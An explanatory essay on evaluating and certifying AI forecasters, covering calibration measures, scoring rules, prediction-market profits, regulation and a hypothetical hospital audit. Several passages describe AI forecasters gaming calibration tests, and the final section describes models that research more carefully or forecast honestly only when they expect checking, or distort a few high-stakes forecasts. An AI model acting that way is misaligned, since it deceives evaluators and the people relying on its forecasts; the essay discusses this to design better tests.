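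The forecaster can remove this error by saying 50% on ten days that it knows will be dry. It has then said 50% on 110 days, 55 of which were wet, so it is perfectly calibrated. But those ten forecasts are useless to anyone planning a picnic, and they make the forecaster's Brier score worse, raising it from 0.125 to 0.1375.

In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) examined the existing calibration measures for forecasts made in sequence and found that all of them were far from truthful. For some simple patterns of outcomes, an honest forecaster gets a large penalty while a strategic one gets almost none. They proposed a new measure, based on a random sample of the forecasts, under which an honest forecaster's expected penalty is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

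This is a strong reason not to train an AI on a calibration measure alone. The developer can instead train it on a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, and calculate calibration error separately to see what needs correcting.

### AI models trained on the metric

Some of these results apply to a trained risk model whose developer has optimized it for a particular test. Perdomo and Recht describe a way to turn a defensive method into a fixed model. The developer runs the method on past cases one at a time and saves the forecasting rule it uses at each step. For each new case, the model picks one of the saved rules at random. On average, the model does about as well on the test as the original method did, as long as the past and new cases are independent draws from the same population.

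That condition replaces the guarantee for arbitrary outcomes. If a hospital starts admitting sicker patients, a defensive forecaster that keeps receiving their outcomes can correct its errors, but a fixed model can't, even if it did well on earlier patients.

A language model trained on past questions can also learn habits that help it pass the test. For example, it could always give the past share of "yes" answers as its forecast, like the constant benchmark in the Polymarket study, and stay calibrated on similar questions without feedback after training.

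Defensive forecasting and calibeating both rely on learning outcomes between forecasts. Without that feedback, an AI can't guarantee that it will pass a calibration test whatever happens. Suppose it must submit 1,000 forecasts before any outcomes are known, and either all of the events will happen or none will. To be calibrated, it must forecast 1 every time in the first case and 0 every time in the second. If it can't tell which case it is in, no strategy guarantees it more than a 50% chance of passing.

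A tester can therefore make gaming harder by collecting all the forecasts before any outcome is known. But good forecasts can look miscalibrated if they all depend on one event, as with the clusters of statements about π, so the tester should choose questions that don't all depend on the same event.

The same reasoning applies to live tests. When the questions are about daily share prices, a developer can add a program that records each outcome and adjusts the next day's forecasts, without changing the underlying model. Good calibration on such a test is weaker evidence of knowledge than equally good calibration on varied questions that the AI answered all at once.

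## Accuracy, calibration and profit in AI forecasts

An AI can make money on a prediction market even if other people could make money by betting against its forecasts. On a market, the AI trades at the market's prices and can skip any question, whereas in a test of exploitability, a bettor chooses the questions and trades at the AI's prices. The profits that AI forecasting companies report come from trading on markets. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. If true, this is good evidence that Kalshi's prices contained mistakes, but it doesn't show that bettors couldn't profit by betting against the AI's forecasts.

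### How profit depends on accuracy and disagreement

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, derive a formula for the profit an AI makes at market prices. Suppose the AI's forecast is p, the market price is q and the outcome is y. In the version based on the Brier score, the AI buys 2(p − q) contracts, or sells if this number is negative, so it stakes more when it disagrees more with the market. Before trading costs, its profit is

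2(p − q)(y − q) = [(y − q)² − (y − p)²] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets, the "score gap", is the market's squared error minus the AI's, so it is positive when the AI was more accurate. The last term, the "divergence", is the squared distance between the forecast and the price, so it is never negative.

The divergence appears because the AI trades at the market price, which is better for it than the halfway price used in the earlier comparison of rival forecasters. At the halfway price, its profit would equal the score gap. Trading at the market price adds half the difference between p and q to the profit on each contract, which comes to (p − q)² across 2(p − q) contracts.

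A large order uses up the best offers on the market, and the rest of it trades at worse prices. Gu and colleagues call this cost the "liquidity loss", so the full formula is

profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

On some prediction markets, a program sets the price and raises it steadily as a trader buys. With the Brier version of this program, a trader who pushes the price from q to p pays the halfway price on average. The liquidity loss then exactly cancels the divergence, so the trader profits only from accuracy. Kalshi and Polymarket instead match traders' offers with each other. A small order there may hardly move the price, so the trader keeps most of the divergence.

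This allows a less accurate forecaster to profit. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the AI forecasts 0.9, the market price is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.6. The AI's expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the market's 0.25, so the score gap is −0.08. But the divergence is 0.16, and adding the two gives an average profit of 0.08. The AI overestimated the contract's value by a lot, but it was right that the price was too low, so it profits by buying 0.8 of a contract at 0.5 when a full contract is worth 0.6 on average.

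In this example, the AI makes a profit on average, before costs, if the true probability is above 0.5, but it is more accurate than the market only if the true probability is above 0.7.

An accurate AI can also lose money by choosing its bets badly. Suppose an election has three candidates. The AI gives them probabilities of 61%, 39% and 0%, the market prices are 0.10, 0.89 and 0.01, and the true probabilities are 5%, 10% and 85%. The AI has the better Brier score, mainly because it is less confident in the second candidate. But if it bets only on its largest disagreement with the market, it buys the first candidate's contract for 0.10, which is worth 0.05 on average. Selling the second candidate's contract at 0.89 would have gained 0.79 on average. Gu and colleagues prove that, ignoring costs, stakes derived from a proper scoring rule are essentially the only ones that guarantee an average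 profit whenever the AI beats the market under that rule.

### Betting at the AI's prices

Now suppose the AI has to trade at its own forecasts, and a bettor treats the market price as the true probability. Gu and colleagues do not analyse this reversed bet, but the same algebra applies to it. The bettor trades 2(q − p) contracts at price p, and its profit before costs is

divergence − score gap.

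In the example, that is 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24. The bettor sells 0.8 of a contract at 0.9, and each full contract is worth 0.6. The same forecast therefore earns the AI 0.08 on the market but loses it 0.24 at its own price. Both traders can profit because the true probability is between the two prices and each trades at the other's mistaken price.

The reversed bet fails only if the score gap is at least as large as the divergence. On a single question, this means the true probability equals the AI's forecast or is even further from the market price. Resisting this one bettor is therefore much harder than making a trading profit.

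For example, suppose an AI forecasts 0.7 on all 1,000 questions in the running example, and a market correctly prices type A at 0.9 and type B at 0.5. The AI is calibrated overall. If it trades on the market, it sells type A, buys type B and breaks even on average, so any fee would make it lose money. A bettor who has seen the market prices and can trade at the AI's price of 0.7 gains 0.08 per question.

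### Results for 18 AI forecasters

Gu and colleagues tested their strategy on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI forecasters, some of which were the same model with different prompts. Each forecaster covered at least 600 settled events on Kalshi and Polymarket. The researchers simulated trades at the prices available when the AI made each forecast and calculated the profit once the outcome was known.

The table shows some of the results as percentages of the money staked. The last column shows the result of the reversed bet, which is not in the paper but is calculated from its figures by subtracting the score gap from the divergence.

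| Forecaster | Score gap | Divergence | Return (95% interval) | Bettor's gain at the AI's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | 11.7 | 27.2 | 38.9 (27.4 to 50.9) | 15.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 29.0 (16.7 to 42.7) | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.9 | 15.9 | 26.7 (14.4 to 41.4) | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | 32.2 | 16.8 (2.3 to 33.3) | 47.6 |
| Kimi K3 | −15.0 | 19.9 | 4.8 (−8.2 to 18.4) | 34.9 |
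| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | 64.8 | −0.2 (−7.8 to 7.3) | 129.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | 45.6 | −6.8 (−13.2 to −0.1) | 98.0 |

Five of the 18 forecasters had significantly better scores than the market, and they earned returns of between 25.9% and 38.9%. Their advantage in accuracy was tiny. The largest, for Gemini 3.1 Pro (B), averaged 0.0076 per forecast. The returns look large because they are percentages of the money staked, and the strategy stakes little when the forecast is close to the price.

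Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) made the highest return, but it would probably have lost money at its own prices. The 95% interval for its score gap ends at 21.1, below the interval for its divergence, which starts at 22.7. The result for Claude Fable 5 is less clear because the interval for its score gap runs from 3.2 to 22.0, and a bettor using market prices might well have failed to make money against it.

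GPT-5.5 (B) seems to have made a profit despite being less accurate than the market, but the evidence is thin. On the plain average of squared errors, the interval for the gap between its score and the market's includes zero. Of the 13 forecasters that scored worse than the market, it was the only one to make a statistically significant profit. If all 13 had a true return of zero and their results were independent, at least one would look this good about a quarter of the time. With another prompt, the same model returned −0.2%, with a narrower interval of −4.6% to 4.4%. The algebra is a better reason than this result to believe that inaccurate forecasters can profit.

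Returns depended heavily on the betting rule. With equal stakes on every market, Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) would have returned 8.6% instead of 38.9%, and Claude Fable 5 would have returned 2.2% instead of 29.0%. A version of Kelly betting that allows borrowing would have wiped out Gemini's bankroll, because it bets far too much when the forecasts are wrong.

The simulation assumes that the AI's orders do not move prices, which may be reasonable for bets of a few dollars but not for a fund's trades. The forecasters also answered different sets of questions, so small differences between their returns mean little. Kagan works at Kalshi's research arm, and Kalshi charges fees on trades, so the company has an interest in evidence that traders can profit. Gu and colleagues have at least published the full betting data for others to check.

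### Calibration error and trading losses

Gu and colleagues compare profit with expected calibration error using an older set of forecasts from Prophet Arena, a benchmark introduced in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. The benchmark adds 20 prediction-market events a day and had 1,367 settled events by October 2025. A search program collects news about each event, and every model receives the same news and current market prices.

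The original study reported that many models had small calibration errors and promising market returns, but took in new information more slowly than markets as an event approached. Gu and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, write, however, that every agent loses money on the leaderboards that turn AI forecasts into trades, although several have better scores than the market.

In the older data, a group of seven forecasters had an average calibration error of 0.024 and lost an average of 8.6%. A group of three had a much larger average calibration error, 0.082, and lost an average of 7.2%. The difference in losses could easily be noise, since the standard errors for single models range from 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points, but there is no sign that the better calibrated group lost less.

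Two well-calibrated models had very different returns. GPT-5.2, at its basic reasoning setting, had a calibration error of 0.013 and lost 4.4%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 0.011 and earned 17.5%.

Both comparisons are imperfect because the models answered different numbers of questions. GPT-5.2 answered 11,789 market questions and Claude Opus 4.6 only 3,172. The models in the group of three answered nearly 30,000 each, compared with about 11,600 for those in the group of seven. Gu and colleagues also report each model's return under the betting rule that worked best for it, but a trader would have to choose a rule in advance.

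A controlled experiment in the same paper avoids these problems. Gu and colleagues made four artificial forecasters by moving real market prices up or down. All four had the same Brier score on the same questions, but they differed in how often they disagreed strongly with the market and how often those disagreements were right. Their losses ranged from 30.4% to 76.8% when their scores were 0.05 worse than the market's, and their gains ranged from 37.7% to 48.8% when their scores were 0.05 better.

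The AI forecaster that stayed closest to market prices had the largest loss, because its small divergence from those prices did little to offset its worse score. A trader therefore can't predict how much a forecaster will earn from its accuracy alone, even when comparing forecasters on the same questions.

### When the AI disagrees strongly with the market

Anyone who has an AI's forecast and the market price can identify in advance the cases where the two disagree strongly. The two profitable models in the older data rarely disagreed much with the market. Gemini 3 was within 0.05 of the market price on 81% of its forecasts, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 69%. DeepSeek R1, which lost money, was that close on only 37%.

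For the seven forecasters with an average calibration error of 0.024, the share of bets that won fell from more than 50% when they disagreed slightly with the market to less than 30% when they disagreed by about 0.5. Some decline is normal, since a trader who buys contracts at 0.10 should expect to lose most of those bets. Returns are a fairer measure because they account for price. When these forecasters disagreed with the market by 0.7 to 0.9, they lost 57.4% of their stakes.

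At disagreements above 0.9, the same forecasters made a return of 191.6%. Only about 1% of their bets were in this range, and a few wins on very cheap contracts can produce such a return, so it is weak evidence that the most extreme disagreements are worth following.

An AI forecast that differs sharply from the market price can still be right. In January 2026, Kalshi's price implied a 98% chance that Dallas would get more than 2 inches of rain that month, while Gemini 3 gave 22%. The weather service had recorded 0.48 inches by 23 January and expected a storm to add 0.5 to 0.8 inches. The market prices were incoherent, because the contract for more than 3 inches cost more than the one for more than 2. The total stayed below 2 inches, and a bet against the event at a price of 0.05 made a profit of 19 times its stake.

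Someone who relies on forecasts but doesn't trade on them has good reason to look at the evidence before acting when a model and the market disagree widely. In these cases, the market was safer to rely on than most of the older models. An overall calibration error of 0.024 doesn't reveal this, because it is an average over all forecasts and large disagreements are rare.

### A live trial with $200

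Gu and colleagues also ran a small trial with real money. A program using Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026, starting with $200. Every two hours, it searched for markets due to close in 2 to 14 days, generated forecasts and adjusted its bets. It traded on 129 markets, paid $26.31 in fees and finished with $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24.2%.

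Gu and colleagues describe a live trade from the end of March, before this trial. The market was on whether the US oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels on 1 April. The reserve had been steady at 415.44 million, but the government had announced a large release of oil, and the contract had fallen to 0.12. Gemini 3 predicted that the next official report would still show the old level, because it would use a measurement from early on a Friday and the government had awarded the first contracts for the release only that same day. The program bought 81 contracts and sold them the next day at 0.87, for a profit of $60.75. After earlier losses in the same market, its net profit was $45.65.

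This trade required careful reading of the settlement rules but no special foresight about oil. A market price is a forecast of how the exchange will settle a contract, which may not be what a policymaker wants to know. Gu and colleagues excluded another market, on the "top AI model" of the month, because its rules did not specify which ranking would decide the result.

Gu and colleagues set out to test only whether the strategy could run with real fees and price spreads, and the trial shows that it can. The trial was much too short and small to show that the profit would last. Even at this small scale, only 236 of the program's 396 orders were filled.

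*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a larger trial by Zhang and others, in which six leading language models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, while the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that such results reflect the timing and size of trades as well as forecasting skill, and that benchmarks should use proper scoring rules instead. This is a good argument for using those rules to choose a forecaster, but trading results still matter to anyone who plans to trade.

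### How many questions it takes to detect a small advantage

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also calculate how long it takes to show that an AI is more accurate than the market. Their benchmark, Foresight Arena, has AI systems submit sealed forecasts on Polymarket questions and compares their Brier scores with those of the market prices. If the true probability is t, the score gap on one question has a standard deviation of

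2 × |p − q| × √(t(1 − t)).

When the disagreement is 0.15 and the true probability is 0.5, this is 0.15, which is much larger than any average advantage the AI is likely to have. The table shows how many unrelated questions a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Average advantage in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
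| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

The first two rows are optimistic. An AI that disagrees with the market by 0.15 on every question and always matches the true probability has an average advantage of 0.15² = 0.0225. With disagreements of that size, an advantage of 0.02 requires nearly perfect forecasts, and 0.05 is possible only if the true probabilities are further from the prices than the AI's forecasts are.

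Smaller advantages are more realistic but much harder to confirm. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov simulated three forecasters that had real information about the true probabilities. After about 350 questions, they led the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but no lead was statistically significant. By the same formula, the 0.0076 lead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) would take about 2,400 questions to detect. An AI that stays closer to market prices would need fewer questions, because its score gap varies less.

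A trading profit can be easier to detect than an advantage in accuracy. The divergence is known as soon as the AI makes its forecast, so it raises the average profit without adding noise. Suppose the AI disagrees with the market by 0.15 and the true probability is always halfway between the two. The AI is then no more accurate than the market, but it earns 0.0225 per question before costs, which a tester could detect in about 275 questions.

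These numbers hold only if the questions are unrelated. In Prophet Arena's 2025 data, the 1,367 events included 72,136 markets, such as one for each team that could win a championship. Counting each market as independent evidence would make the results look far more certain than they are. Gu and colleagues avoid this by treating each event as one unit when they calculate their intervals.

### Errors on particular subjects

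The comparisons so far use market prices as the benchmark, but prices can also be wrong in predictable ways. In a 2026 PNAS paper, preprinted as *The knowability of the future*, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues checked about a million forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, made from hours to years ahead. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, and the preprint reports that this was true even early on, when little information was available.

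Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, comments that you "can't beat that". Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration is a poor standard because a sports market, like the constant rain forecaster, could meet it by giving every team a 50% chance. But the overall result is not enough even for a reader who cares only about calibration, because the PNAS paper also found systematic errors in what it calls "highly consequential areas".

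Blizovsky (2026), in *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב*, a Hebrew news report on the study, writes that the platforms overestimated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out in the overall figures, as in the 1,000-question example.

Bettors know a question's subject in advance, so they could have sold a contract on every conflict question. Even if trading costs made that unprofitable, the prices could have misled a government that used them to plan for war.

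Researchers have measured some similar weaknesses in AI forecasts. Besides the losses on large disagreements, Gu and colleagues found that language models do substantially worse on "mentions" questions, which ask whether someone will say a particular thing in public. They excluded these questions from the live trial. They also stopped trading three hours before each event, because Prophet Arena had found that models fall behind markets near the end.

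These results don't show whether AI forecasts are too high or too low on particular subjects, such as wars or elections. Gu and colleagues report one calibration error for each model across all subjects. The earlier Polymarket study by Li and colleagues gives Brier scores by subject, but a Brier score doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. Alexander complains that forecasters keep underestimating AI progress, while the PNAS study found the opposite error for technology as a whole. Both could be true, since AI is only one part of technology.

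An AI that sees market prices may also copy their errors. If prices for conflict questions are 0.08 too high and the AI always stays within 0.05 of them, its forecasts will be at least 0.03 too high. Comparing its score with the market's would not reveal this bias, because the AI could beat the market by being a little less wrong.

A tester could look for such errors in the data Gu and colleagues published. Detecting an average error of 0.05 takes roughly 400 unrelated questions in each subject, or 4,800 for the 12 subjects in the PNAS study. The Prophet Arena data used for the artificial forecasters covers 3,511 events, so it might be enough for common subjects such as sport. Testing conflict questions would be harder, because many may be about the same war.

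## Certifying probability estimates for high-stakes use

Certifying an AI forecaster means vouching that its probabilities are good enough for a particular use, so the right tests depend on the user. The AI that answers 0.7 to all 1,000 questions is safe for someone acting on the forecasts alone and causes a small loss for someone who can tell type A from type B. An insurer who sells cover priced at 0.7 could lose much more. If customers know their own type, only those with type A questions will buy, and the insurer will lose an average of 0.2 per contract.

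| Standard | What the tester needs | What it catches | What it misses | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Forecasts on related questions, but no outcomes | Probabilities that contradict each other | Any error that obeys the laws of probability | Someone facing an adversary who wants a guaranteed profit |
| Calibration | Many outcomes at each forecast value | Values that are too high or too low overall | Errors that cancel out between groups | Someone acting on the forecasts alone |
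| Brier score | A rival's forecasts on the same questions | Forecasts less accurate than the rival's | Errors the rival shares, and most errors on rare events | Someone choosing between forecasters |
| Multicalibration | A list of groups, with many outcomes in each | Errors within a listed group | Errors in small or unlisted groups | Someone whose extra information is the group |
| Outcome indistinguishability with queries | Outcomes and access to the model | Errors that show up when a test combines several of the model's answers | Patterns too complex for the tests, or missing from the records | Someone whose extra information is in the records |
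| Running betting test | Outcomes that arrive one after another | Errors that come and go over time | Errors that no bettor was looking for | Someone facing an adversary who knows no more than the bettors |
| Trading profit | A market with prices | Forecasts that lose money at market prices | Errors that others could exploit at the AI's own prices | Someone who plans to trade |

None of these standards protects a user from an adversary who knows more than the tester did, such as a hacker who has already found a way in. It makes sense to check coherence first, because that doesn't require known outcomes, then check calibration overall and within groups on past cases, and start a betting test once people are using the forecasts.

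### Why rare events are the hard case

Suppose a model estimates that patients have a 0.001 chance of a fatal reaction to a drug, and the true chance is 0.01. The error adds only 0.009² = 0.000081 to the expected Brier score, which would be 0.0099 even with perfect forecasts. But a bettor who buys contracts on the reaction at a price of 0.001 can expect to get back ten times their stake.

If the bettor knows the true rate and sizes its bets for the fastest growth, each fatal reaction multiplies its money by ten, and each patient without one costs it 0.9% of its money. Two reactions among the first 170 patients would be enough to multiply its money by 20, though reaching that total would take about 213 patients on average. Showing that a rival forecast of 0.01 has a better Brier score would take about 2,000 patients, because that comparison is equivalent to a bet priced halfway between the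 two forecasts.

Smaller errors in rare-event forecasts take far longer to find. The table gives the same calculation for four errors.

| Forecast | True rate | Added Brier score | Cases to multiply money by 20 | Events among those cases | Cases when searching 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 245 | 37 | 620 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 67 | 13 | 170 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000001 | 7,700 | 15 | 19,700 |
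| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.000081 | 213 | 2 | 540 |

In the second and third rows, the event is twice as likely as forecast. Detecting either error takes about 13 to 15 events, but when events are rare, it takes more than 100 times as many cases to produce that many. A hospital with 20,000 patients a year would see 7,700 cases in five months. Yearly forecasts of the chance of a pandemic would take 7,700 years to provide as many. A regulator could pool 400 nuclear reactors and reach that number in 19 years, but only by assuming that the reactors are similar and their accidents unrelated.

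The last column assumes that the tester splits the starting money equally among 100 groups, so the one successful bettor has to multiply its share by 2,000. All the cases must come from the group with the error, so if that group makes up 5% of patients, the 620 cases in the first row require 12,400 patients.

Certifying a forecast requires more than failing to find errors in it. Suppose a model forecasts a rate of 0.001, and a tester wants to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 0.002. About 1,500 cases without an event would be enough. But if the forecast is exactly right, the chance of seeing no events in 1,500 cases is only 22%, so the tester would usually need a longer record to certify an accurate model.

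### An illustrative certificate for a hospital

The following scheme is an illustration with invented numbers, and no regulator uses it. A hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year, and a model estimates the probability that each will return within 30 days. For simplicity, suppose all its forecasts are close to 0.10.

1. Before anyone looks at the outcomes, the hospital fixes the version of the model, a tolerance of 0.02 and a list of 20 groups, each with at least 5% of the patients.
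2. An outside auditor tests the model on last year's 20,000 patients, whose records the developer has never seen.
3. The auditor may also query the model with real or altered records.
4. After release, 21 imaginary bettors bet against the forecasts. One covers all patients and starts with half the money. The others cover one group each and share the rest.
5. If the bettors' total money reaches 20 times the starting amount, doctors stop relying on the model while the auditor investigates. At 100 times, the hospital withdraws it. The certificate also ends after a year, or whenever the developer changes the model.

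With a year of data, the second step can show that no group's average is badly wrong, but it can't show that the model is multicalibrated to within 0.02. The smallest groups have 1,000 patients each, so if the true rate is 0.10, the observed frequency in one of them will usually be within 0.019 of it. When the auditor checks 20 groups, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.029 in one of them. Dividing each group into five forecast levels would leave about 200 patients per cell, and the auditor would have to allow gaps of up to 0.074 to avoid false alarms.

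In the third step, the auditor could change only a patient's postcode, or submit the same record twice, and see whether the forecast differs. Queries can in theory also expose faults that don't show up in past forecasts.

The betting test needs the tolerance because no real model is perfect. Without it, if the model forecast 0.10 and the true rate were 0.11, the general bettor would push the total past 20 after about 6,800 patients, or four months. Doctors would then lose a useful model over an error of one percentage point. The bettors must buy at 0.02 above the forecast and sell at 0.02 below it, so that they profit only from larger errors.

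Suppose the readmission rate among all patients then rises to 0.15. A general bettor who guesses the new rate correctly needs about 925 patients, which is 17 days of discharges plus a month's wait for the last outcomes. If the rate rises only in one of the smallest groups, that group's bettor needs about 1,680 patients, or 20 months. The certificate would expire before then, so the bettors should keep their money when the hospital renews it. More seriously, patients in that group would get poor forecasts for 20 months before anyone had strong evidence of it.

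If the model stays within its tolerance, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20 for the suspension and 1 in 100 for the withdrawal. These limits assume that one patient's return doesn't help predict another's, an assumption that would be wrong during a flu outbreak.

An outbreak could also leave the hospital short of beds in a way that no test of individual forecasts would catch. About 385 patients leave the hospital each week, and if their returns are unrelated, usually 27 to 50 of them will be back within a month. Infections could make many patients return together, even though each forecast is calibrated. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) discusses the same gap in weather forecasting, where centres rarely check calibration beyond single locations. It recommends several simple checks, such as one on the average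 across all locations and another on the spread between them, and uses e-values to run the checks as the data arrive. The hospital could add a bettor on the weekly total of returns.

### What official texts ask for now

The EU's AI Act, US guidance on medical devices and the main reporting standard for medical prediction models all deal with performance in subgroups, but none sets a minimum level of calibration.

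| Text | Status | Calibration | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Law, but the high-risk rules apply only from December 2027 | Not mentioned | In the instructions for use, "when appropriate" |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Non-binding draft | Prognostic tools "may need" an analysis | A plan for analysing them |
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting standard for research papers | An example of a performance measure | Results for key subgroups |

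*Article 15* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", and providers must declare that level and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. Under *Article 13* (European Commission), the instructions must also describe, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), the technical documentation must also justify the choice of metrics and give the accuracy for relevant groups.

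"Accuracy" in the Act broadly means how well a system does its intended job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show how a poorly chosen metric can mislead, using the example of a skin cancer app that claims to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always returned "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population. European standards bodies are preparing a standard on how to select and validate metrics, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to leave the hard choices to providers, most of whom are allowed to assess their own compliance. A regulator could reasonably argue that a model whose job is to give probabilities isn't accurate unless they are calibrated, but the Act's articles don't require that reading.

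These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Council of the EU's June 2026 press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The EU can also limit how far the Act applies where the law on medical devices already has similar requirements for AI.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists calibration plots among the methods for checking a continuous risk score. It recommends that developers analyse results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, clinical site and equipment. But a developer who makes no specific claim about a subgroup needs only "reasonable numbers" of patients in it, not enough for a statistically reliable result. A model could therefore have a serious error in a small subgroup and still meet the recommendation.

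The guidance also covers several points in the hospital illustration. Developers should fix the analysis before the study begins and keep the test data hidden from the people who build the model. They should also examine any filter that rejects "low-quality" cases, because discarding difficult patients makes a model look better than it is. The FDA suggests recalculating the results as if the model had failed on every rejected case. It also recommends monitoring after release, but generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices cleared as equivalent to an existing one.

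The FDA still listed this guidance as a draft in July 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for guidance in fiscal year 2027. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI that language-model forecasters use.

Other US changes may reduce scrutiny of risk scores. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score for a specific disease failed one of the conditions for avoiding regulation as a medical device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* reports that the 2026 version drops this statement, so some scores may now avoid review if they meet the other conditions. The National Law Review notes that the new version also removes most of the language that automatically subjected software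 for time-critical decisions to regulation.

The federal office for health information technology (ASTP/ONC) has proposed ending its requirement for AI "model cards", which give users information about a model. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* would remove 34 of the 60 criteria in a certification programme for health software. Healthcare Dive reports that the office considers many of the criteria redundant or too burdensome. Some may be, but a hospital needs the kind of information a model card could contain to choose sensibly between risk models.

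*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist of 27 main items for reporting on prediction models. Under the checklist, researchers should name every measure they used to evaluate a model, such as calibration, and report results with confidence intervals for key subgroups. They should also report any recalibration, the number of patients and events, and enough detail for others to test the model. A paper can meet every item and still report that its forecasts are badly calibrated, so following the checklist doesn't mean that a model is good. But a hospital that wanted to set up a scheme like the one above would find much of what it needs in a paper that follows TRIPOD+AI.

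### Changed conditions and forecasts that alter outcomes

All the tests depend on future cases resembling past ones, or at least on outcomes arriving soon enough to reveal a change. The FDA warns in draft guidance that new patient populations, new disease patterns and corrupted data can make a model worse after release. It adds that staff may not notice the decline if the process is highly automated, or if the doctor who sees the forecast isn't the one who sees the patient later.

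Monitoring the incoming data can give an earlier warning because it doesn't require waiting for outcomes. If the average age of patients jumps by ten years, the hospital can review the model the same week. But risks can change while the incoming data look the same. A new treatment might halve patients' risk, for example, and the error in five-year survival forecasts would take years to appear.

Forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. Suppose the hospital's model correctly gives some patients a 0.40 chance of returning, and the hospital responds with home visits that lower it to 0.20. The bettors then make money by selling at 0.38, and the hospital suspends the model even though its estimates were correct before the visits. If the developer retrains the model on the new records, it will estimate these patients' risk at 0.20, the visits will stop, and the risk will go back up to 0.40.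 Article 15 requires providers to guard against such feedback loops, but only in systems that continue to learn after release.

A forecast that makes itself come true is more dangerous, because it passes the tests. Harford quotes a related warning from the author Carissa Véliz that the only sure way to predict where people will be is to put them there. If doctors give up on patients with a high forecast risk of death, more of those patients will die, and the model will look well calibrated. Or suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is 10%, but an 80% chance if the forecast is 80%, because the higher forecast makes depositors rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast would be calibrated, but publishing 80% would make failure eight times as likely.

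Comparing similar patients with and without the home visits could show what the model's forecasts mean. The hospital would have to choose at random who gets a visit, since nurses would otherwise pick the patients who worry them most. Random selection is hard to justify once the hospital knows that the visits work.

### Questions that nobody can score in time

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. Suppose an AI says that an outbreak has a 10% chance if a country closes its border and a 30% chance if it doesn't. If the government closes the border in all 100 such cases, only the 10% forecasts can be checked against outcomes. If the risk with an open border was really 12%, the record wouldn't show it, and the government would keep closing the border for very little benefit. A betting test wouldn't reveal the error either, because bets on the 30% forecasts would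 be refunded.

Consistency checks still work on these forecasts. To observe a few outcomes as well, the government could take the other option in 5 of the 100 cases, selected at random. It might accept this for minor policies, but hardly for a pandemic.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer a policymaker's question. If recessions help the opposition win elections, the economy may well be weak whenever the opposition wins, even if the opposition didn't cause the weakness. Alexander describes a possible solution in which the AI makes separate forecasts for many combinations of background facts, changing only the policy within each. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI. No study has yet shown how well this works.

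The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study such questions. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which nobody can do with an election. Alexander acknowledges that the real world is harder to forecast, but he hopes that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts will be similar in both settings. That is plausible, but researchers can't test it within the game.

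Calibration on distant questions is hard to test in time to be useful, since hardly anyone will still be using a 2026 forecasting system by the time we know whether the rate of colds has halved by 2040. A tester can substitute shorter-term questions, but a good record on events within a year is weak evidence of calibration on forecasts fourteen years ahead, because unexpected inventions and policies have much longer to add up. For distant questions, a certificate could cover coherence and the quality of the evidence, but not calibration.

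### Models that behave differently when tested

A language model that recognises a test might research the questions more carefully than it does in ordinary use, or give honest forecasts only when it expects someone to check them. The running betting test reduces this problem because it uses the forecasts that doctors receive. It works less well against a model that distorts only a few important forecasts, such as one that a government uses to decide whether to evacuate a city.

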